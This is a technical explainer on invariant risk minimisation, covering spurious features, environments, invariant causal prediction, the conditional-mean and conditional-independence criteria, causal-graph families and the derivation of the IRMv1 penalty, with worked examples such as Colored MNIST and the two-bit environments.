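# Invariant risk minimisation: its conditional-independence criterion, its training penalty and its known limits

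## Background: spurious correlations and data from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method of training predictive models on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, so that they rely only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to address a common failure of machine learning, in which a model does well on data like its training data but badly elsewhere because it has learned a regularity that held only where the training data came from. Researchers usually state the aim as a conditional independence: given the features, the label does not depend on the source. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends this principle, which he helped propose, but describes the empirical evidence for IRM over ordinary training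 as limited.

### Cows and camels

In the standard example, a neural network must tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so the network can label nearly all the pictures correctly from the colour of the ground. A network that relies on this colour then mislabels a picture of a cow on a beach.

Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but it comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For two pictures taken at the seaside, "cow" was not among the top five labels. A few pictures are weak evidence, and the paper's main evidence comes from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network trained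 on ten of the sites misclassified 19% of animal images from those same sites and 41% of images from nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new sites. The scenery around the animal is therefore only part of the problem; lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site. The network is now old, but the data are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife classifier on them and on photographs from the Serengeti.

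Now suppose the cow pictures come in two batches from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on pasture in the first batch and 90% in the second. Green ground is strongly associated with cows in both batches, but not equally, which suggests that the association depends on where the pictures were taken. A feature like green ground, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between sources, is a *spurious feature*. A feature like the shape of a cow, which should identify the animal equally well in either country, is an *invariant feature*.

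Engineers usually discard this clue before training by merging and shuffling all their data, so that training and test examples resemble each other as closely as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them, which removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. IRM uses this information, so it needs the batches kept separate.

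### Environments and risk

Each batch is an *environment*: one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. For an environment e, write these as X^e and Y^e. The *risk* of a predictor f in that environment is its expected loss there,

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)],

where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, for instance by its squared error. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the ordinary way to train: choose the f with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. If camels follow the same pattern on sand, the rule "green means cow" is right on 80% of one batch and 90% of the other, and nothing in the pooled average counts against it. Lopez-Paz adds that driving the training error all the way to zero does not cure this. The network can keep the colour rule for the majority and simply memorise the exceptions, and what it has memorised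 is no help with a new cow on a new beach.

The quantity that matters for the beach is the *out-of-distribution risk*, the largest risk over all the environments under consideration, including those that supplied no training data:

R^OOD(f) = max over e in 𝓔_all of R^e(f).

The training environments 𝓔_tr are a small part of 𝓔_all. Nobody can compute this maximum from data, since most of the environments it covers are hypothetical, so any claim about it depends on what one assumes about 𝓔_all. Guarding against a wide range of environments can also reduce accuracy in the milder ones. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cow and camel problem in which the usual background accompanies 95% of the animals in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the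 background. That is the right choice where the association has reversed completely, but the predictor is less accurate than it could be wherever the usual background still accompanies more than half of the animals.

### An example in three equations

To say which environments belong in 𝓔_all, Arjovsky and colleagues borrow the language of causal models. A *structural equation model* is a list of equations, one per variable, each stating how the variable gets its value from its direct causes and some random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention produces a new environment. Their Example 1 has three variables:

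- X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 by least squares. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The full set of environments, 𝓔_all, allows any change to the equations for X1 and X2, and any noise variance for Y up to some finite limit. Only the mean of Y given X1 must stay the same.

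Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1, by the second equation. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives the covariance of Y and X2 divided by the variance of X2, which is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). Regressing Y on both combines two estimates of Y. X1 differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the coefficient is 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2.

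| Inputs to the regression | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Squared error | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.952 |

Only the first row has the same coefficient in both environments, but its error is ten to twenty times that of the others. (Predicting a constant zero is also stable, but useless.) X2 predicts Y very well in both training environments, but it is spurious because its usefulness depends on the noise level and the third equation, both of which may change.

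Suppose an intervention sets X2 to one million regardless of Y. Any predictor with a non-zero weight on X2 then has a very large error, which grows without limit as the constant increases, so its out-of-distribution risk is infinite. Setting X1 to ever larger values likewise rules out any weight on X1 other than 1, because Y moves one for one with X1. The only remaining rule is to predict that Y equals X1, and its risk never exceeds the limit on the noise variance.

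### Why ERM and worst-case training keep the effect

If the two environments contribute equally to the pool, ERM gives the same weights as it would for a single environment with σ² = 15, namely 0.0625 on X1 and 0.9375 on X2. Its squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. Predicting from X1 alone gives errors of 10 and 20, so no procedure that minimises only average error would choose it.

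Worst-case training, also called robust learning, minimises the largest risk among the training environments instead of the average risk. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, worst-case training amounts to ERM with the environments reweighted. Their proof restates the problem as finding the smallest number M such that every environment's risk, less its baseline, is at most M. A solution then comes with a non-negative weight for each environment, such that the weighted sum of the risks has zero gradient at that solution.

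In Example 1, reweighting the two environments gives the same least-squares solution as a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20. The coefficient on X2 therefore stays between 0.909 and 0.952, far from zero, whichever baselines are used. With no baselines, the noisier environment always has the larger error, so the solution is that environment's own regression, with coefficients of 0.048 on X1 and 0.952 on X2. With the variance of Y as the baseline, a choice Arjovsky and colleagues take from earlier work, the solution is the regression for the less noisy environment, with coefficients of 0.091 and 0.909.

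Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, tested ERM on a ten-dimensional version of the example with three environments. At test time they shuffled the effect variables across data points, which breaks their link to Y. In the least noisy environment, ERM had a squared error of 1.62, against 0.05 for a model trained on data with the effect variables already shuffled. In the noisiest environment, the errors were 24.2 and 19.9, a proportionally much smaller gap.

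Arjovsky and colleagues write that worst-case training yields predictors that work well for σ between 10 and 20, while the invariant predictor works well for all σ. But if only the noise changes, the invariant predictor has the smaller error only when σ² is below roughly 0.9. At σ² = 100, its squared error is 100, compared with about 1.1 for the worst-case predictor (with no baselines). The argument for giving up X2 therefore rests mainly on the other kind of change, in which something interferes with X2 itself. Someone who is sure that this will never happen should keep X2.

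### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of using several environments to find stable predictors is older than IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used it to find the direct causes of a target variable. If nobody intervenes on the target itself, its distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. In the linear case their assumption is that

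Y^e = μ + X^e γ + ε^e,

where the intercept μ and the coefficients γ are the same in every environment, the noise ε^e is independent of the causes, and, crucially, it has the same distribution everywhere.

Invariant causal prediction, the procedure of Peters and colleagues, tries every subset of the observed variables. For each subset, it regresses Y on those variables and tests whether the fit is the same in all environments. The faster of its two versions fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the parts of Y left unexplained, have equal mean and variance in each environment. The procedure then outputs the variables common to every subset that passes. The true set of causes passes with high probability, and whenever it does, the output contains only true causes. This guarantee is the method's main attraction. In simulations over 100 settings, with the permitted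 rate of false selections set at 5%, Peters and colleagues found that their procedure stayed within the limit, while the rates of all the rival methods reached 40% or more in some settings. The guarantee makes the procedure cautious, however, and with a single environment, for example, it selects no variables.

Example 1 breaks the assumption about the noise. For the correct subset, X1 alone, the residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects it. The empty subset also fails, with variances of 20 and 40. The residual variances differ by only about 2% for X2 alone and 4% for X1 and X2 together. Given unlimited data, the procedure rejects all four subsets and returns nothing, which is harmless. With a thousand examples per environment, a test for equal variances will usually fail to detect such small differences. The faster version would then tend to accept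 both subsets containing X2 and name X2, an effect of Y, as its cause. When their assumptions fail, Peters and colleagues expect either an empty answer or, under some further conditions, a fairly mild mistake. They also sketch an extension for interventions on the target, but it assumes these occur in only a few of the environments.

The method is also hard to apply to images, because it selects among variables that have already been measured. No pixel causes a picture to show a cow, and no fixed subset of pixels represents the cow's shape, since the animal may be anywhere in the frame. Aubin and colleagues built a small version of this problem by rotating the inputs of their linear examples, so that every observed coordinate mixes causes with effects. They left subset-selection methods out of their comparison for that reason.

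The number of subsets to search also grows exponentially. With p variables there are 2^p subsets, so an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the variables first and limiting the size of the subsets. For their yeast data, with 6,170 genes, they kept ten candidate causes per target and tried subsets of at most three, or 176 subsets per target. Such shortcuts require a few strong candidates. Gu and colleagues showed that the difficulty is not specific to this algorithm. Even with two environments and linear models, deciding whether any non-empty subset has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm handles every case unless P = NP. The same paper gives an estimator that is efficient under additional conditions.

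*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) replaces the search over subsets with continuous optimisation. However, it counts a model as invariant when its mean squared error is the same in all environments. The causal model in Example 1 also fails this test, with errors of 10 and 20.

More noise in Y makes the best prediction less accurate but does not change the prediction itself. In both environments of Example 1, the best prediction of Y from X1 is X1. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the same classifier be optimal in every training environment, which is a weaker condition than equal residuals. They also let the model learn its own features instead of choosing among the observed variables.

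## The criterion: the label is independent of the environment given the features

### One classifier for every environment

A model trained by IRM has two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w(Φ(x)), or w ∘ Φ for short. (Papers on IRM call w a classifier even when it predicts a number.) The criterion concerns the features. In Definition 3 of the 2019 paper, Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments 𝓔 if there is one w that is optimal in all of them:

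w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every e in 𝓔.

The minimum is taken over all functions from features to predictions. The definition does not refer to causes, or even to the distribution of the label. Its implications for the data depend on the loss, and they are simple for the two most common losses.

Fix Φ and one environment e. Since w̄ may be any function, its value at one feature value h places no constraint on its value at another. Minimising the risk therefore splits into a separate small problem for each h, which is to choose the number a with the lowest expected loss among the examples whose features equal h. For squared error, let m be the mean label among those examples. Then

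E[(a − Y^e)² | Φ(X^e) = h] = (a − m)² + Var(Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h).

The variance does not depend on a, so the best choice is a = m. For cross-entropy with a label of −1 or +1, let p be the probability of +1 among the same examples. The best output is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Since m = 2p − 1, this equals log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), so every mean has exactly one best output and every output belongs to exactly one mean. With either loss, then, a single w can be optimal at h in two environments e and e′ only if

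E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h].

This is the *conditional-mean criterion*, which requires the mean of the label given the features to be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state the equivalence in a sentence. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof, which is essentially the argument above, and close a small gap in it. The gap arises when the features determine the label, because p is then 0 or 1 and no finite output minimises the cross-entropy. Their amended definition requires that, for every ε > 0, some w comes within ε of the optimum in every environment.

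The equality has to hold only at feature values that occur in both environments, that is, where the supports of Φ(X^e) and Φ(X^e′) overlap. (The *support* is the set of values that a variable can take in an environment.) At a value that occurs in only one environment, w can use that environment's mean. A representation can therefore satisfy the criterion trivially by identifying the environment. For example, if every wildlife camera stamps its own name on its pictures, a representation that keeps the name never takes the same value at two cameras, so it satisfies the criterion even if it also keeps all of the scenery.

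### The stronger form

Most later papers state the criterion differently. They treat the environment as a random variable E, recorded for each example, and require

Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), or equivalently P(Y | Φ(X), E) = P(Y | Φ(X)).

The *conditional-independence criterion* requires the label to be independent of the environment given the features. It covers the whole distribution of the label, whereas Definition 3 covers only its best prediction. The 2019 paper uses a different definition. According to a footnote in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the criterion comes from the work of Peters and colleagues on invariant causal prediction and from two later papers, one of which is Koyama and Yamaguchi's *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (2020). Earlier work applied the criterion to a fixed subset of the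 measured variables, but Koyama and Yamaguchi apply it to any function of the input.

The same condition has a form in terms of information. The conditional mutual information

I(Y; E | Φ(X)) = H(Y | Φ(X)) − H(Y | Φ(X), E)

is the drop in uncertainty about the label, measured by the entropy H, when someone who already has the features also learns the environment. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of E given Φ(X). Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, described IRM in these terms in a blog post in 2019. Koyama and Yamaguchi arrive at the same quantity as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between P(Y | Φ(X), E) and P(Y | Φ(X)). Its size depends on how many examples each environment contributes. Whether it is zero does not, provided that every environment contributes some. Later work builds penalties on it.

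The stronger form implies the weaker one, because two identical label distributions have the same best prediction under any loss. The weaker form implies the stronger one whenever the label's mean determines its whole distribution, as it does for a binary label. The two forms are also equivalent for several classes under cross-entropy, because the best prediction is then the full list of class probabilities. Most experiments on IRM are classification tasks, so the distinction makes no difference for them.

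The difference between the two criteria matters in regression. In Example 1, X1 passes the conditional-mean criterion but fails the conditional-independence criterion, because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. A short calculation with the variances shows that every linear combination of X1 and X2, the pair itself and a constant also fail the conditional-independence criterion. Taken literally, this stronger criterion would leave IRM with no usable linear feature in the example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM. When Koyama and Yamaguchi tried their method on the linear tests of Aubin and colleagues, they left out the one built on Example 1 because it breaks their condition.

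The weaker form seems the better choice when only a best guess is needed, since the noise level does not affect that guess. Someone who also needs a range has reason to want the stronger form. In the first environment of Example 1, Y lies within 5.2 of X1 90% of the time, but in the second it does so only about 75% of the time.

### The two-bit environments

Kamath and colleagues use a model small enough to check the criterion by hand. It is a stripped-down version of Colored MNIST, a digit-classification test in which colour predicts the label in training and misleads at test time. In each of these *two-bit environments*:

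- Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability
- X1 equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability α
- X2 equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability β_e

The two flips are independent. The error rate α is the same in every environment, but β_e varies. X1 corresponds to the digit's shape and X2 to its colour. As in the original Colored MNIST, α is 0.25, and β_e is 0.1 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second.

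Among examples with X1 = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.75 in both environments. Among examples with X2 = 1, the probability is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. When both features equal 1, Bayes' rule gives

0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.675/0.7 ≈ 0.964

in the first environment and 0.6/0.65 ≈ 0.923 in the second. The table adds two further representations, a constant and the product of the two features. It also gives two amounts of information, for a pool in which the environments have equal shares.

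| Features kept | Case | Probability that Y = 1, first environment | Second environment | Information about Y in the features (bits) | Further information from the environment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a constant) | all examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | X1 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0 |
| X2 | X2 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.390 | 0.014 |
| X1 and X2 | both = 1 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.489 | 0.012 |
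| X1 × X2 | product = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is I(Y; E | Φ(X)), and a representation meets the criterion if its entry is zero. The violations are much smaller than the 0.390 bits that X2 carries about the label, but they are easy to detect, because with a thousand examples from each environment the sampling error on the 0.9 and the 0.8 is less than two percentage points.

Kamath and colleagues checked all 15 non-empty sets of input values and found that only three representations pass, apart from relabellings: the constant, X1 alone, and the product. The product depends on the colour but still passes, because whether shape and colour agree has no bearing on the label. The best classifier built on the product therefore gives the same output whatever the product's value. So a representation that passes may still contain the spurious feature, and the criterion's guarantee applies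 to the predictor built on the representation.

Predicting from X1 alone works better than following the colour in a new environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the ERM predictor, which follows the colour, is also wrong 90% of the time there. Its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. The best predictor from X1 alone has a loss of 0.375, the same as in training, and always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5.

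### Why the criterion needs a demand for accuracy

The constant representation passes because the label is 1 half the time in both environments, but it is useless for predicting the label. IRM therefore minimises the total risk over the training environments among the predictors that satisfy Definition 3. Koyama and Yamaguchi's equivalent is to maximise the mutual information I(Y; Φ(X)) subject to the conditional-independence criterion. Of the three representations that pass in the two-bit environments, only X1 carries any information about the label, so both versions select it.

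A constant stops passing as soon as the mean label differs between environments. This is a special case of a more general fact. If the label is independent of the environment given the features, then the environment cannot carry more information about the label than the features do:

I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; Φ(X)).

Suppose 50% of labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another, and each environment supplies half of the data. Knowing the environment then provides 0.147 bits of information about the label. Any representation that satisfies the criterion must provide at least as much information about the label, and its features must account for the entire rise in positives.

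### Matching the distribution of the features

Much of the earlier work on changing environments belongs to *domain adaptation*, in which a model learns from labelled data in a source environment and unlabelled data in a target environment. A common approach is to learn features with the same distribution in both, so that nobody could tell from the features where an example came from. The condition is

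Φ(X) ⊥ E.

In an appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues test this condition on the case just described, where half of the examples are positive in the source, 9/10 are positive in the target, and nothing else differs. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, so do the predictions. A classifier that is accurate in the source predicts "positive" for half of the examples there, so it also predicts "positive" for half of those in the target.

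The resulting accuracy in the target is at most 60%, not 20% as the appendix states. At best, the 50% of examples that are predicted positive are all positive, and the 10% that are negative are all predicted negative. At worst, all the negative examples are predicted positive, which leaves 40% correct, so an accuracy of 20% is impossible. The argument still holds after the correction, but in a milder form. Always answering "positive" would be right 90% of the time in the target, and in this example a classifier trained on the source alone carries over without loss. Changing the share of predicted positives only shifts error between the two environments, and their error rates always add up to at least 0.4, the difference between 9/10 and 1/2.

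In the two-bit environments, the condition fails in the opposite way, by admitting the wrong feature. X2 equals 1 in half of the examples whatever β_e is, so its distribution is the same in every environment and it satisfies the condition. It also predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled examples, against 75% for X1. A method that minimised training error subject to Φ(X) ⊥ E would therefore choose X2, the colour.

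Matching can also discard a feature that the predictor needs. Koyama and Yamaguchi built a variant of Colored MNIST with an additional blue channel, which is switched on more often in some environments than in others. The label agrees with the digit 75% of the time when the channel is off, but only 25% of the time when it is on. A predictor that uses both the digit and the blue channel can therefore be right 75% of the time in any environment, while one that trusts the digit alone is right only 25% of the time in the worst environment. The matching condition rejects the blue channel because its frequency varies, but the conditional-independence criterion keeps it if the digit is also included, because together they have the same relationship to the label in every environment. In their experiment, the worst-environment accuracy was 17.6% for ERM, 43.0% for IRM and 59.4% for a network trained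 with their own penalty. They conclude that their network uses the blue channel, since the digit alone would give 25%. IRM did better than ERM but still fell below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

### Matching within each label

A second family of methods compares the features separately for each label, so that cows, for instance, have the same feature distribution in both countries, and so do camels:

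Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y.

Requiring P(Φ(X) | Y) to be the same in every environment distinguishes X1 from X2 in the two-bit environments. Among examples with Y = 1, the share with X1 = 1 is 0.75 in both environments, while the share with X2 = 1 is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other, so only X1 meets the condition. When the label frequencies are equal across environments, this condition implies the conditional-independence criterion, because P(Φ(X) | Y) and P(Y) together determine P(Y | Φ(X)). Arjovsky and colleagues accept that, in principle, the condition would solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does.

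The two conditions are no longer equivalent once the balance of the data changes, and how they differ depends on whether the label causes the feature or the feature causes the label. For example, X1 alone has a 25% error rate, and the second environment can become unbalanced in two ways. Either the label causes the feature and the share of examples with Y = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, or the feature causes the label and the share with X1 = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

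| Quantity that must stay fixed | Condition | Label causes feature | Feature causes label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all examples with X1 = 1 | Φ(X) ⊥ E | 0.5, then 0.7 | 0.5, then 0.9 |
| Share with X1 = 1 among those with Y = 1 | Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | 0.75, then 0.75 | 0.75, then 0.964 |
| Share with Y = 1 among those with X1 = 1 | Y ⊥ E given Φ(X) | 0.75, then 0.964 | 0.75, then 0.75 |

X1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in all four cases, but which condition it satisfies depends on the causal direction. When the label causes the feature, X1 satisfies matching within each label but fails the IRM criterion. When the feature causes the label, the reverse is true.

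The right-hand column is a small example of a general result in the appendix of the 2019 paper. Suppose Y is a function of a discrete input, with random label errors at a fixed rate, and only the input distribution changes between environments. A representation that keeps the whole input then satisfies the IRM criterion. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that matching the distribution of the features within each label would instead reject every informative representation, for all pairs of input distributions except a set of measure zero.

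Kamath and colleagues consider requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment. They find this too strict for some problems, since no representation can meet it if the label frequencies differ between environments.

### Which condition fits which causal graph

The two columns of the table suggest that the right condition depends on the direction of causation. Wang and Veitch (2022) formalise this as a theorem in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. They assume that hidden factors Z, such as the lighting in a photograph, affect the input but not the label. The *stable part* of the input is everything that would have stayed the same if Z had been different. A hidden variable U influences both Z and the label, possibly through the stable part, which makes Z a spurious predictor of the label. The environments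 differ only in the distribution of U. Under these assumptions, the causal graph must belong to one of three families, and each implies a different condition for features that use only the stable part.

| Family | Path from the environment | Condition that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → stable part | Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome | E → U → Y ← stable part | Φ(X) ⊥ E |
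| Confounded descendant | E → U → stable part → Y | Y ⊥ E given Φ(X) |

The last column follows from the standard rules for reading independence off a causal graph. In a chain of arrows, conditioning on a middle variable makes the two ends independent. When two arrows point into the same variable, the variables they start from are independent, but conditioning on the shared variable makes them dependent.

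Screening for diabetic eye disease is an anti-causal problem, because the disease damages blood vessels in the retina and the damage shows in the photograph. Wang and Veitch take the example from a study of a screening system in 11 Thai clinics, where room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops also affected the photographs. The disease may be more common among one clinic's patients, but it looks the same in the vessels everywhere. These stable features are therefore independent of the environment given Y, but Y still depends on the environment given the features. The IRM criterion thus fails for the features a doctor would want, which is why IRM can fail when label frequencies change between environments.

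In a confounded-outcome problem, the stable part and the environment influence the label separately. Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. The verdict depends on the quality of the text and on the readers' mood, which may differ between books and electronics. Text quality has the same distribution for both kinds of product, so Φ(X) ⊥ E holds. Among reviews that readers found helpful, however, a weak text is more likely to come from the product with the more generous readers, so the features depend on the environment once Y is fixed. Invariance helps least in this family, because the link between text and verdict can also vary with the product, so without further assumptions even perfectly stable features do not guarantee accurate predictions in a new environment.

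The IRM criterion is right for the third family. Here the stable part consists of the direct causes of the label, and the rest of the input may include effects of the label. For example, a disease might be predicted from a large set of medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its consequences. Hospitals differ in how common the causes are, but a given set of causes leads to the disease equally often at every hospital. Peters and colleagues also aimed to find the direct causes of a target. This is the only family in which stable features automatically come with a single classifier that is optimal in every environment.

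Features that use only the stable part satisfy the matching condition, but features that satisfy the condition may still use the unstable part, as the camera names do. Wang and Veitch therefore treat each condition as a relaxation of the goal of using only the stable part, with the advantage that it can be checked on data. A condition that belongs to a different graph is not such a relaxation, and they warn that enforcing it may make a model rely more on the spurious factors.

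Choosing the condition thus requires knowing how the labels were produced, which can be disputed even for simple images. The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two invented students. One reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that a handwritten digit is an effect of its label, since the writer had the number in mind before drawing it. The other replies that in most image datasets the picture causes the label, because an annotator looked at the picture to label it. By that reasoning, the IRM criterion suits cow photographs labelled by annotators, but an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy is anti-causal.

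Data from balanced environments cannot show which way causation runs between Y and X1. In the table for X1, the first number in every row is the same in both columns. Wang and Veitch also observe that, in the two-bit environments, either direction of causation explains the data and either condition leads to the same predictor, as long as the label is balanced in every environment. They class Colored MNIST as anti-causal, although each label is assigned from the digit, with some random errors, and the colour is then assigned from the label.

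There is some evidence that the choice matters outside toy problems. Wang and Veitch cite an earlier comparison in which methods that match features within each label consistently beat methods that match them overall, and they note that its test problems were anti-causal. That fits their theorem, but they offered the explanation after the results were known. They also leave open how often differences between real environments have any of the three structures.

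## From the criterion to a penalty: IRM and IRMv1

### The constrained problem

IRM looks for the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy Definition 3. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over e in 𝓔_tr of R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every e in 𝓔_tr.

The first line is ordinary training, but the second makes the problem hard because each constraint contains its own minimisation. To check a single candidate Φ, one must find the best classifiers in each environment and see whether the environments share one. Any change to Φ can change all of these classifiers. In the two-bit environments, Kamath and colleagues could go through all 15 sets of input values. But a neural network learns in thousands of small steps, and each step would need a complete inner training run for every environment.

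*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the inner runs by turning the constraints into a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and predictions come from the average of all the classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk in its own environment. The game reaches equilibrium when no change to a single classifier would reduce its environment's risk. The average is then optimal for every environment, because changing any one classifier can turn the average into any other allowed classifier. This works for any family of classifiers that is closed under addition and under multiplication by a constant, so the classifiers need not be linear.

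Arjovsky and colleagues took a different route, which most later work followed. They drop the constraints and add a penalty for violating them:

sum over e in 𝓔_tr of [ R^e(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ].

D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and the penalty weight λ sets how much this matters relative to low risk. D should be differentiable so that gradient descent can reduce it. Most of the derivation concerns the choice of D, starting with linear classifiers and squared error.

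### A penalty that jumps and one that does not

For squared error, the best linear classifier on given features has a formula, the usual least-squares solution:

w_e = E[Φ(X^e) Φ(X^e)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(X^e) Y^e].

Arjovsky and colleagues use Example 1 to show that the squared distance between w and w_e is a bad choice for D, though an obvious one. Let the features be X1 and c·X2, where c controls how much of the spurious variable is included, and let w = (1, 0), which predicts that Y equals X1. The penalty should be smallest at c = 0 and grow as c moves away from 0.

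In the environment with σ² = 10, the least-squares coefficients on X1 and X2 are 1/11 and 10/11. Multiplying X2 by c divides its coefficient by c, so the squared distance from (1, 0) is

(10/11)² · (1 + 1/c²).

This distance is 1.65 at c = 1 and about 8,265 at c = 0.01, and it grows without bound as c approaches zero. At c = 0 itself, the second feature vanishes, (1, 0) becomes optimal, and the distance drops to zero. The invariant solution is therefore an isolated point. Gradient descent would move away from it, towards large c, where the distance levels off at 0.83 (the paper incorrectly gives this limit as zero). Arjovsky and colleagues also tried regularising the regression heavily, but this did not solve the problem.

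The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which inflates the coefficient of a feature as the feature shrinks. Their remedy is to undo the inversion and measure how far w violates the *normal equations*, the conditions that define the least-squares solution:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E[Φ(X^e) Φ(X^e)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X^e) Y^e] ‖².

The vector inside the norm has one entry per feature, the mean product of that feature and the prediction error. If an entry is not zero, the feature can linearly predict some of the error, so changing its coefficient would reduce the risk. In the example, the entry for X1 is zero and the entry for c·X2 is −cσ². The penalty is therefore c²σ⁴, or 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second. Both are parabolas with their minimum at c = 0. In general, D_lin is zero exactly when w is an optimal linear classifier for the environment. But D_lin is not convex for a general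 Φ, so gradient descent may still stop at a poor solution.

### Fixing the classifier

When training adjusts both Φ and w, it can reduce D_lin just by rescaling them. Multiplying every feature by a number γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged, but multiplies D_lin by γ². In the example with c = 1, where the features include the whole of X2, the penalty in the first environment is 100, but rescaling with γ = 0.01 reduces it to 0.01. A network could therefore make the penalty small by shrinking its features, without learning anything about invariance.

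Scale is one case of a wider redundancy. For any invertible map Ψ, the features Ψ ∘ Φ with the classifier w ∘ Ψ⁻¹ give the same predictor as Φ with w, so any non-zero linear classifier can be turned into any other by changing the features to match. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier at some non-zero w̃ and train only Φ, to find features for which w̃ is the best classifier in every environment. Rescaling the features no longer helps, because with w̃ fixed it changes the predictions and hence the risk.

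If any non-zero w̃ will do, so will (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first. It seems odd that a method for learning representations should need only one feature. Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper explains why this is enough in the linear case. Let Φ be a matrix and v = Φᵀw the coefficients of the whole predictor on the original inputs, and let each risk R^e be convex and differentiable in v. Then v comes from some Φ and some w that is optimal in every environment if and only if

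vᵀ ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e.

To prove the equivalence, we first assume that w is optimal in environment e, so the gradient of the risk with respect to w is zero. By the chain rule, this gradient is Φ∇R^e(v), and multiplying it by wᵀ gives vᵀ∇R^e(v) = 0. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to the gradients ∇R^e(v) in all environments, we can choose a Φ that maps them all to zero and has v in its row space. Then v = Φᵀw for some w. The gradient of the risk with respect to this w is zero in every environment, so by convexity w is optimal in all of them. The simplest such Φ has a single row, v itself, with w = 1.

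In Example 1, v = (1, 0) satisfies the condition because the gradient of half the squared error there, (0, −σ²), is orthogonal to v. The gradient is not zero, because giving some weight to X2 would reduce the risk in both environments. But a classifier cannot make that improvement if its representation contains only X1.

For a general v = (a, b), the condition in each environment is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

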